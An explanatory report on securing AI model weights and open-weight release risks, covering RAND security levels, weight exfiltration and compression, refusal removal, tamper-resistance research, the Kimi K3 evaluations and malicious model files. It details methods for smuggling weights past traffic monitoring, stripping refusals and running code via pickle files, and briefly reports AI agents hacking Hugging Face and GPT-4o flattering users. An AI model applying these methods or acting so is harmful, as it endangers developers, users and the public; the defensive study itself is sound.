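RAND defines a security level for each class of attacker and describes a benchmark system that should meet it. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

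| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
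| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came through people with legitimate access, so SL2 would have been the wrong standard for preventing them.

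RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a developer can't secure the weights without cutting that number drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

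In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and suggested that the missing technology might take about five years to develop. Work has begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) now gives SL3 a much more detailed standard, with 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack methods. RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency, and designed them so that an organisation could implement them step by step within 6 to 12 months.

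### What companies, universities and small auditors can reach

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or slightly below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

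OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are investing in security. Protothema reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

A university with a separate, locked-down facility for defence research could probably reach SL2 there and meet some of SL3, but an ordinary university computing cluster, which many students and visitors share, would fall well short. Campus Technology's *Navigating CMMC 2.0* (2025) explains that US universities entrusted with sensitive defence information must meet a three-tier cybersecurity standard, which the Defense Department is phasing into contracts over three years. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 calls for the top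 tier of that standard, along with a set of NIST rules for protecting sensitive information. University of Arizona's *Building a Robust Maturity Model* says its security office began introducing parts of those NIST rules to campus IT staff in 2024.

A small auditor would struggle with staffing. Even SL2 calls for qualified security personnel to be available at all times, and SL3 adds an insider-threat detection programme and well-funded attack exercises by elite outside teams. A firm of ten people would have to buy most of this from somebody else. But fewer people need access than at a frontier company, and the firm has no customers to serve online. RAND's warning that nobody could defend a model against the top states applied to systems connected to the internet. An auditor can run a model on a disconnected machine in a locked room, which blocks most remote attacks but does little about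 bribery, burglary or tampered equipment.

A thief needs only one copy, so a model's weights are only as secure as their least secure holder. If a developer at SL3 sends its weights to an auditor at SL2, the weights are protected only to SL2 for as long as the auditor keeps them.

### Getting terabytes out unnoticed

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out, and their size helps the defender. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected network. With such a limit, the minimum time for a theft is

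time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × egress rate)

At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, transferring two terabytes of weights takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the file 16-fold, it shrinks to 125 gigabytes and the transfer takes about 35 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports achieving that compression with a small model. With no limit and a connection as fast as the one that delivered LLaMA, transferring the uncompressed file would take two and a half hours.

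These times assume that the thief uses all the permitted traffic. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid detection needs ten times as long, or about two weeks with compression.

A limit also has to leave room for legitimate work. Brown and colleagues estimate that someone using a text service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. At 1 megabyte per second, a service could supply nearly 3 million such people if their use were spread evenly over the day, but only about 56,000 if each also received one image a day. For each token, one main layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 activation values, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so an evaluator could download that layer's activations for only about 30 tokens per second. The limit would hardly affect evaluators who need only text, but it would severely slow those who want raw activations.

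RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, who is right seems to depend largely on what the system sends out.

OpenAI has adopted stricter controls. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says the company blocks internet connections by default and requires approval for each exception. It also keeps much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet and other networks.

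### Compressing the weights before stealing them

Brown and colleagues studied an intruder who has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests. The intruder can read the unencrypted weights but cannot plug in a drive. Because the defender inspects outgoing traffic, the intruder has to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. They model the time T, in days, and the chance of success as

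T = M × c / (E × N × s)

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. N is the number of fake accounts, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The chance that the defender notices the theft on any one day is p.

For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, they assume up to 200,000 fake accounts, up to a tenth of the output for hidden data, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the upper values and 16-fold compression, the formula gives these results:

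| What the service sends | Time, uncompressed | Success | Time, compressed 16-fold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 375 days | 69% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 7 days | 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 99% | 9 hours | Over 99% |

The detection rate is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If the defender had a 5% chance of noticing each day, the uncompressed theft through text and images would succeed only 0.2% of the time, while the compressed theft would still succeed about 69% of the time. The model also leaves out the attention that heavier traffic may attract and the computing power that compression uses on the compromised server, either of which could expose the thief.

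A thief compressing stolen weights can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, whereas ordinary quantization has to leave a model that runs well immediately. Brown and colleagues split each layer's weights into small groups and replace each group with a reference to the closest entry in a codebook, a short list of typical patterns. With 256 patterns and groups of eight weights, for example, an 8-bit reference replaces eight 16-bit numbers, leaving about one bit per weight. They then compress the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they train the model further to recover its performance.

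They tested this on two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Original score | Bits per weight after compression | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The main claim of 16-fold compression is based on the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold compression, so the 35-hour transfer would take about 40 hours. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the compressed weights had preserved most of the original model's ability.

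The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the loss may be due more to limited training than to a limit on compression. Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models compress better, and that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold. That figure is speculative because they based it on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test the resulting model. No direct measurements exist for models near the frontier. Companies often serve models at 4 bits per weight, and a thief who finds such a file could shrink it only fourfold by compressing it to one bit, compared with 16-fold for a 16-bit file.

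### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting weights by changing them. They first trained a model to be harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so they added a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. This made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which would lengthen a 35-hour theft to 36–38 hours.

They also examined a defence that keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Inside a language model's attention layers, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the result through the product W_QᵀW_K. The defender can pick any invertible matrix O and replace them with

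W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q and W_K′ = OW_K

The product stays the same because O⁻¹ and O cancel. If the defender changes O every day, pieces stolen on Monday do not fit pieces stolen on Tuesday. But a thief can use the unchanging product to work out a common form for the pieces. Researchers made one recovered layer useful again with only tens of training steps, although rebuilding a whole model this way appeared much harder. The defence could slow a thief down, but its strength against a determined one is unclear.

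The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden signature that identifies a stolen copy but does not prevent the theft. The researchers encoded the time and place of origin in a 128-bit message, added error correction, and embedded the result by slightly changing randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still read the whole message after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens.

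They did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. Their method for repairing a compressed model uses about 800 times as much training as the watermark test, and compression to one bit per weight might erase the watermark's small changes to the weights anyway. Watermarks are better suited to catching careless recipients than professional thieves. If a developer gives each auditor a differently marked copy and one is posted unaltered, the developer has a good chance of learning whose copy leaked. Recipients who know this have a reason to be careful, but the deterrent can fail, as it did when an employee leaked Mistral's watermarked model.

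### Confirmed thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. RAND says most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly, unlike the people who put LLaMA and Mistral's model online.

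### Imitation without the weights

In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains their own model on those answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting model has different weights but picks up some of the original's abilities. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original.

Attackers can copy only part of a model exactly through an online service. Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the exact final layer of a deployed language model through its API, but that layer is a small part of the model.

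OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using distillation to copy its models improperly, and Babel reports that OpenAI has since added protections against it. RAND's measures include capping the number of requests from one account and screening for suspicious ones. These can slow an imitator, but a customer asking many varied questions can look much like one collecting training data, and an imitator can spread requests over many accounts.

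Withholding weights from auditors does little to prevent distillation while the developer sells the same model's answers to the public. An unreleased model is different because its evaluators may be the only outsiders who can collect its answers. Access to token probabilities would make each answer more useful for imitation, since the probabilities also show how likely the model was to produce other words.

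## What can a holder of the weights do that the developer cannot stop?

Someone who steals a model, an auditor who keeps a copy too long and a member of the public who downloads open weights all have a file they can run and change without asking anyone. The only remaining safeguards are the ones the developer trained into the model.

### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

A developer cannot ban someone who runs their own copy of a model, because that person doesn't need an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because it runs the model those people were using.

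Some control remains when people rent computing power. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that cloud companies also run open-weight models for customers. These companies can watch for abuse, but a customer they ban can go to another provider or buy hardware.

A holder of the weights can choose not to use a safety filter that the developer publishes alongside the model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Such a filter can still prevent some accidents and help businesses that want a safe product.

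A copy of the weights still has the model's refusal training and the gaps in its knowledge, but the holder can train the model further. Refusals in particular take little training to remove.

### How easily refusals come off

A holder of the weights can easily remove a model's refusals without removing what it knows. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the US developer Thinking Machines, cites research showing that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and that people can remove them by changing a single direction in the model's activations. Hobbyists call this "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Most people who want a model without refusals can therefore download one that somebody else has altered, if they are willing to trust a stranger's file.

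Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well refusals hold up in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran nine attacks on each model and gave each attack 40 tries at finding its best settings. They only accepted results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The attacker's problem was therefore to

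maximise H(θ′) subject to U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ)

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the model after tampering, and U is the exam score. H is the average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing it is.

For every model, at least one attack produced a rating above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the worst ratings were between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up test, in which Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the ratings, so a company that adapts a model for its own business can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

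The limit on how much ability a model can lose keeps these results realistic. When the researchers removed the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%, and a model damaged that badly would be little help to a criminal even if it complied with every request. A high rating also doesn't prove that the answers would work, because the graders judge how convincing an answer is without trying it out.

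According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), a holder of the weights needs only minutes and dozens of training examples to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found the same fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies people already had.

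Ordinary software has a similar problem, but most users of a faulty program want the fix, while someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard used only prompts to get Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and then alerted Moonshot. Moonshot could block that method on its own service, but any copy of Kimi 2.6 that someone has already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

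A developer that regrets a release cannot stop a determined holder from using or sharing the weights. It can slow their spread by taking down the download page, and it can publish a better model so that people have less reason to use the old one.

Permanence also makes safety testing harder. A developer has to judge both what the model can do on release day and what people will get out of it years later, with better fine-tuning methods and tools. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training and longer reasoning can significantly improve on a model's advertised abilities, and that nobody understands this untapped potential well in open-weight models. Tests before release are therefore more reliable for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it will stay safe.

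### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, grouped by the stage of a model's life at which they arise.

| Stage | Problems | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; how dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
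| Training | 3 | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to teach false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Testing under tampering | 4 | How to build sound benchmarks; which changes reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | How easily attackers could reconstruct withheld parts of a model; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
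| Tracing copies | 3 | How to make watermarks last; how to tell which model descends from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

Developers said little about most of this in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the year's most downloaded open-weight model families. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, though some meant data for later fine-tuning. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. None mentioned training against tampering, staged release or tracing. Developers may have taken steps they did not document, and practice has changed since. Z.AI, whose documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Thinking Machines tested altered versions of its own models before publishing them.

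Solving the tracing problems would help after a release but could not reverse it. Only work on the first two groups could make the weights themselves safer, by training a model to resist tampering or keeping dangerous knowledge out of it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Most defences change a finished model so that harmful fine-tuning works badly on it. Some simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack fails. Others use unlearning, which is extra training meant to erase a topic from the model.

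The designers of these defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best ones last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even honest tests can overstate a defence's strength, because a defence that withstands the attacks its designers tried may fail against one that uses a different learning rate or different data.

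Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested seven such defences with a full search over attack settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a defence called TAR lowered the average rating after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79. A version published by TAR's inventors did better in the worst case, lowering the rating by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Two other defences cut Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, about the same as random guessing, and the attacks still mostly succeeded.

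Some defences worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the rating for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the rating below 0.82 on any model. These methods may be worth using against careless fine-tuning, but they do not justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without refusals.

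### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more work than removing a refusal. In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the UK institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data, trained models on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this further training, and filtering did not harm their general abilities. The University of Oxford (2025) equates the 300 million tokens to 25,000 scientific papers and calls filtering more than ten times as effective as the best earlier methods.

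Casper and colleagues estimated that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though the filter also threw out many harmless documents.

The university overstated the result when it said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The experiment shows how much training the models withstood, and someone with more data or time can train them further. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Assembling good training data may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much that would hinder attackers.

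Two newer experiments tried to improve on document filtering, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to restore medical ability after token filtering as after unlearning. The gap grew with model size because unlearning weakened faster than token filtering did. Larger models of every type needed less fine-tuning to regain the ability, relative to the computing power spent on their original training, which is a bad sign for frontier models.

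Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two steps are

ordinary training: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L_F(θ)

L measures how badly the model predicts the text it is supposed to learn, and L_F measures how badly it predicts medical text. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, η for the step size, and c for the suppression strength, which was 5 in most models and 3 in the largest. Ordinary training makes the model better at prediction, while suppression makes it worse at predicting medical text.

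They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
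| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression is the only method in the table whose advantage grows sharply with model size. In the largest model, its advantage is 20 times that of document filtering. Its side effects were mostly on biology, the neighbouring subject, where the largest model did somewhat worse than with document filtering alone.

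The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model read in training, or roughly 175 papers at the length Oxford's figures imply. The result isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested knowledge of biological threats. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested medical questions instead, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one, and its lead over the token-filtered one had disappeared by the end.

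### What still defeats filtering

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included text containing the answer. Many people now connect models to search tools, so a gap in a model's knowledge matters less than it would if the model worked alone. A model that knows a subject may still search and judge sources better than one that doesn't, as human experts do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

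Results are less encouraging for specialised biology models, which work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on public data.

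Filtering also depends on separating dangerous text from useful text. Much hazardous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a developer can leave out. But hacking uses the same skills as fixing software, so a developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also make the model worse at programming and at defending computers. Filtering can fail even in biology; Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective for gpt-oss.

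A theoretical paper questions how researchers should interpret the successes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) starts from the case of perfect filtering, in which the weights contain no information about the excluded data:

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

D_H is the harmful data, Θ is the trained weights, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The equation describes what the model has learned so far, but does not determine how quickly it will learn something new. To show this, the researchers rewrote the attention matrices of a *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its behaviour. In their runs, an unfiltered model then became slower to attack than a filtered one. The number of steps an attack needs can therefore depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on what the model has not learned. Filtering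 may still be useful, but a developer should not treat a slow recovery in one test as a guarantee.

### How much does one more release add?

If an equally dangerous model is already available, releasing another may change little. People who debate open weights call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases − expected harm if it does not

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new open-weight model with. It may add little risk compared with other open-weight models and still add a lot compared with closed models, whose developers can ban criminals.

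NTIA used this comparison in its 2024 report to the US president. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. But the plan depends on warning signs appearing before a dangerous release, since the government cannot recall a model that is already on thousands of hard drives. If an open-weight model were found to have a serious new ability only after its release, that would be strong evidence against the plan.

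The dispute returned in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies replied on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 as of August 3.

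The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. In their view, attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and more people can find and fix flaws in a model that anyone can examine. They also say that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

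A recent incident supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation, according to CBS News. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A closed developer could solve this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service. The signatories' case would weaken if such services met defenders' needs, or if attackers exploited each new open-weight model faster than defenders patched their systems.

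Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the letter's most prominent holdout. In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and industrial-scale distillation.

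Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from wide access. He thinks it at least as likely that it will help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. This view would be weaker if experiments showed that people with an unrestricted model did no better at the difficult steps than people without one, or if there were evidence that most serious misuse happens on closed services despite their safeguards. His proposal also depends on cooperation that does not yet exist. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part.

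Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the chip and cloud companies that signed the letter. The Next Web also points out that Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument itself in June. When the US government restricted two of its models, it objected that the capability was widely available elsewhere, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison is partly fair, but GPT-5.5 is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor and withdraw, so its availability is weak evidence of how much risk another set of open weights would add.

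Thinking Machines takes a position between these two. It wants developers to widen access in steps, from a limited online service to a monitored public one, then hosted fine-tuning, and finally open weights, as long as the evidence at each step supports going further. Defenders would use their early access to find and fix weaknesses.

Thinking Machines applied a marginal-risk test to its two Inkling models. Four outside organisations tested the models before release, and the company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking that existing open-weight models did not already give, so the company published the weights. It did not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard, which agrees with the evidence from tampering tests.

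This approach has two weaknesses. The first is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn publish models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say its model added little, even though the total increase may be large. The company partly guards against this by also asking whether a model makes harmful abilities easier to use. The second is that people planning serious misuse can avoid the monitored stages and wait for the weights. If release were regularly followed by harmful uses that the earlier stages had not revealed, the case for relying on those stages would be much weaker.

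The historical record does not yet settle the dispute. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* noted that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The absence of such misuse is evidence about the models available then, but much weaker evidence about models that can carry out a long cyberattack by themselves.

### The case of Kimi K3

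Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Forkast reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the download is about 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Just holding the weights in memory would take 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 is behind the frontier depend on what people measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with a median guess of six. For comparison, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found slightly older open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had put one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 8 months behind across a wider range of abilities.

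UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3's hacking ability in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for this work, and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

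The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a route deliberately left for the attacker, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations. Within that limit, K3 could do meaningfully more than earlier open-weight models. It was clearly weaker than closed models, but it could be used without monitoring. Cost would not deter many attackers who rent access to such a model. UK AISI estimated that one run of the same simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at its developer's advertised prices.

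K3 had hardly any refusals to remove, so removing them would add little to the risk from hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the institutes' tests. By publishing the weights, Moonshot mainly gave up its ability to watch users, ban them and improve the safeguards later. Filtering the training data instead would have been difficult, because the abilities that make K3 useful for hacking also make it useful for programming.

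K3 was available online for only 11 days before its weights became public. The institutes published their first results after seven days, which left four days for anyone to act on them. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run. Defenders who already had access to the leading closed models had months to prepare for attacks of this strength, but others had very little warning.

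## What can a model file or container do to the person who runs it?

Anyone who handled a model's files before the recipient got them could have altered them. The files may contain code that attacks the recipient's computer, and the weights may contain a backdoor that makes the model misbehave in situations the recipient never tests.

Suppose an auditor downloads a model from a public site and runs it on a machine that also stores passwords and confidential reports. The files go through several steps before the model answers its first prompt, and a stranger's code can run at most of them. Unless restricted, that code can do whatever the auditor's account can do, including reading the reports and sending them over the internet.

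### Fetching the files

Downloading only copies files to disk, so nothing in them runs yet. The danger at this step is getting the wrong files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. An attacker can publish an altered copy of a known model as an improved version, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or change the files in transit or in a cache of earlier downloads.

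The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released in April. An account called Open-OSS copied the model's description and told users to start the model with a script. On Windows, the script installed a program designed to take screenshots and collect data from browsers, chat accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. Hugging Face then disabled the repository.

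The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the attack without changing anything on Hugging Face. Users could have avoided the attack by following a link from OpenAI's site instead of trusting the download count.

### Deserializing the weights

A program has to turn the downloaded file back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Most instructions put a number or some text into memory, but others look up a Python function by name and call it:

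result = F(x)

The file supplies both the function F and its argument x. In a harmless model file, F might build a table of weights and x might describe the table's shape. An attacker can instead choose an F that runs operating-system commands and put a command of their own in x. Python calls F while it is still reading the file, before the user has given the model a prompt.

Python's developers let pickle files call functions when loaded because rebuilding a complicated object can require it, and their documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust. Attackers use the format. The security company Rapid7 analyzed model files that, when loaded, downloaded a script and ran it without saving it to disk.

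Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of them. The file starts with a header that gives each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader can check each entry with arithmetic:

end position − start position = rows × columns × bytes per number

A table with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns at two bytes per number must take up exactly 536,870,912 bytes. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so to run code, an attacker would need to find a programming error in the loader.

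PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has a mode that still uses pickle but accepts only tables of numbers and simple values. Either method protects this step, but the user still needs code for the model's architecture. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the risk returns if that code comes from an unverified source.

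Software built on these formats can also reintroduce the problem. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library for image models that let a malicious model file run code. A researcher reported the flaw in February, and the advisory came out on July 30 with a fix available.

### Reading the configuration

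The loading software also reads the model's configuration files. These look like plain data, but some settings name the code the software should use, and an attacker can choose those names.

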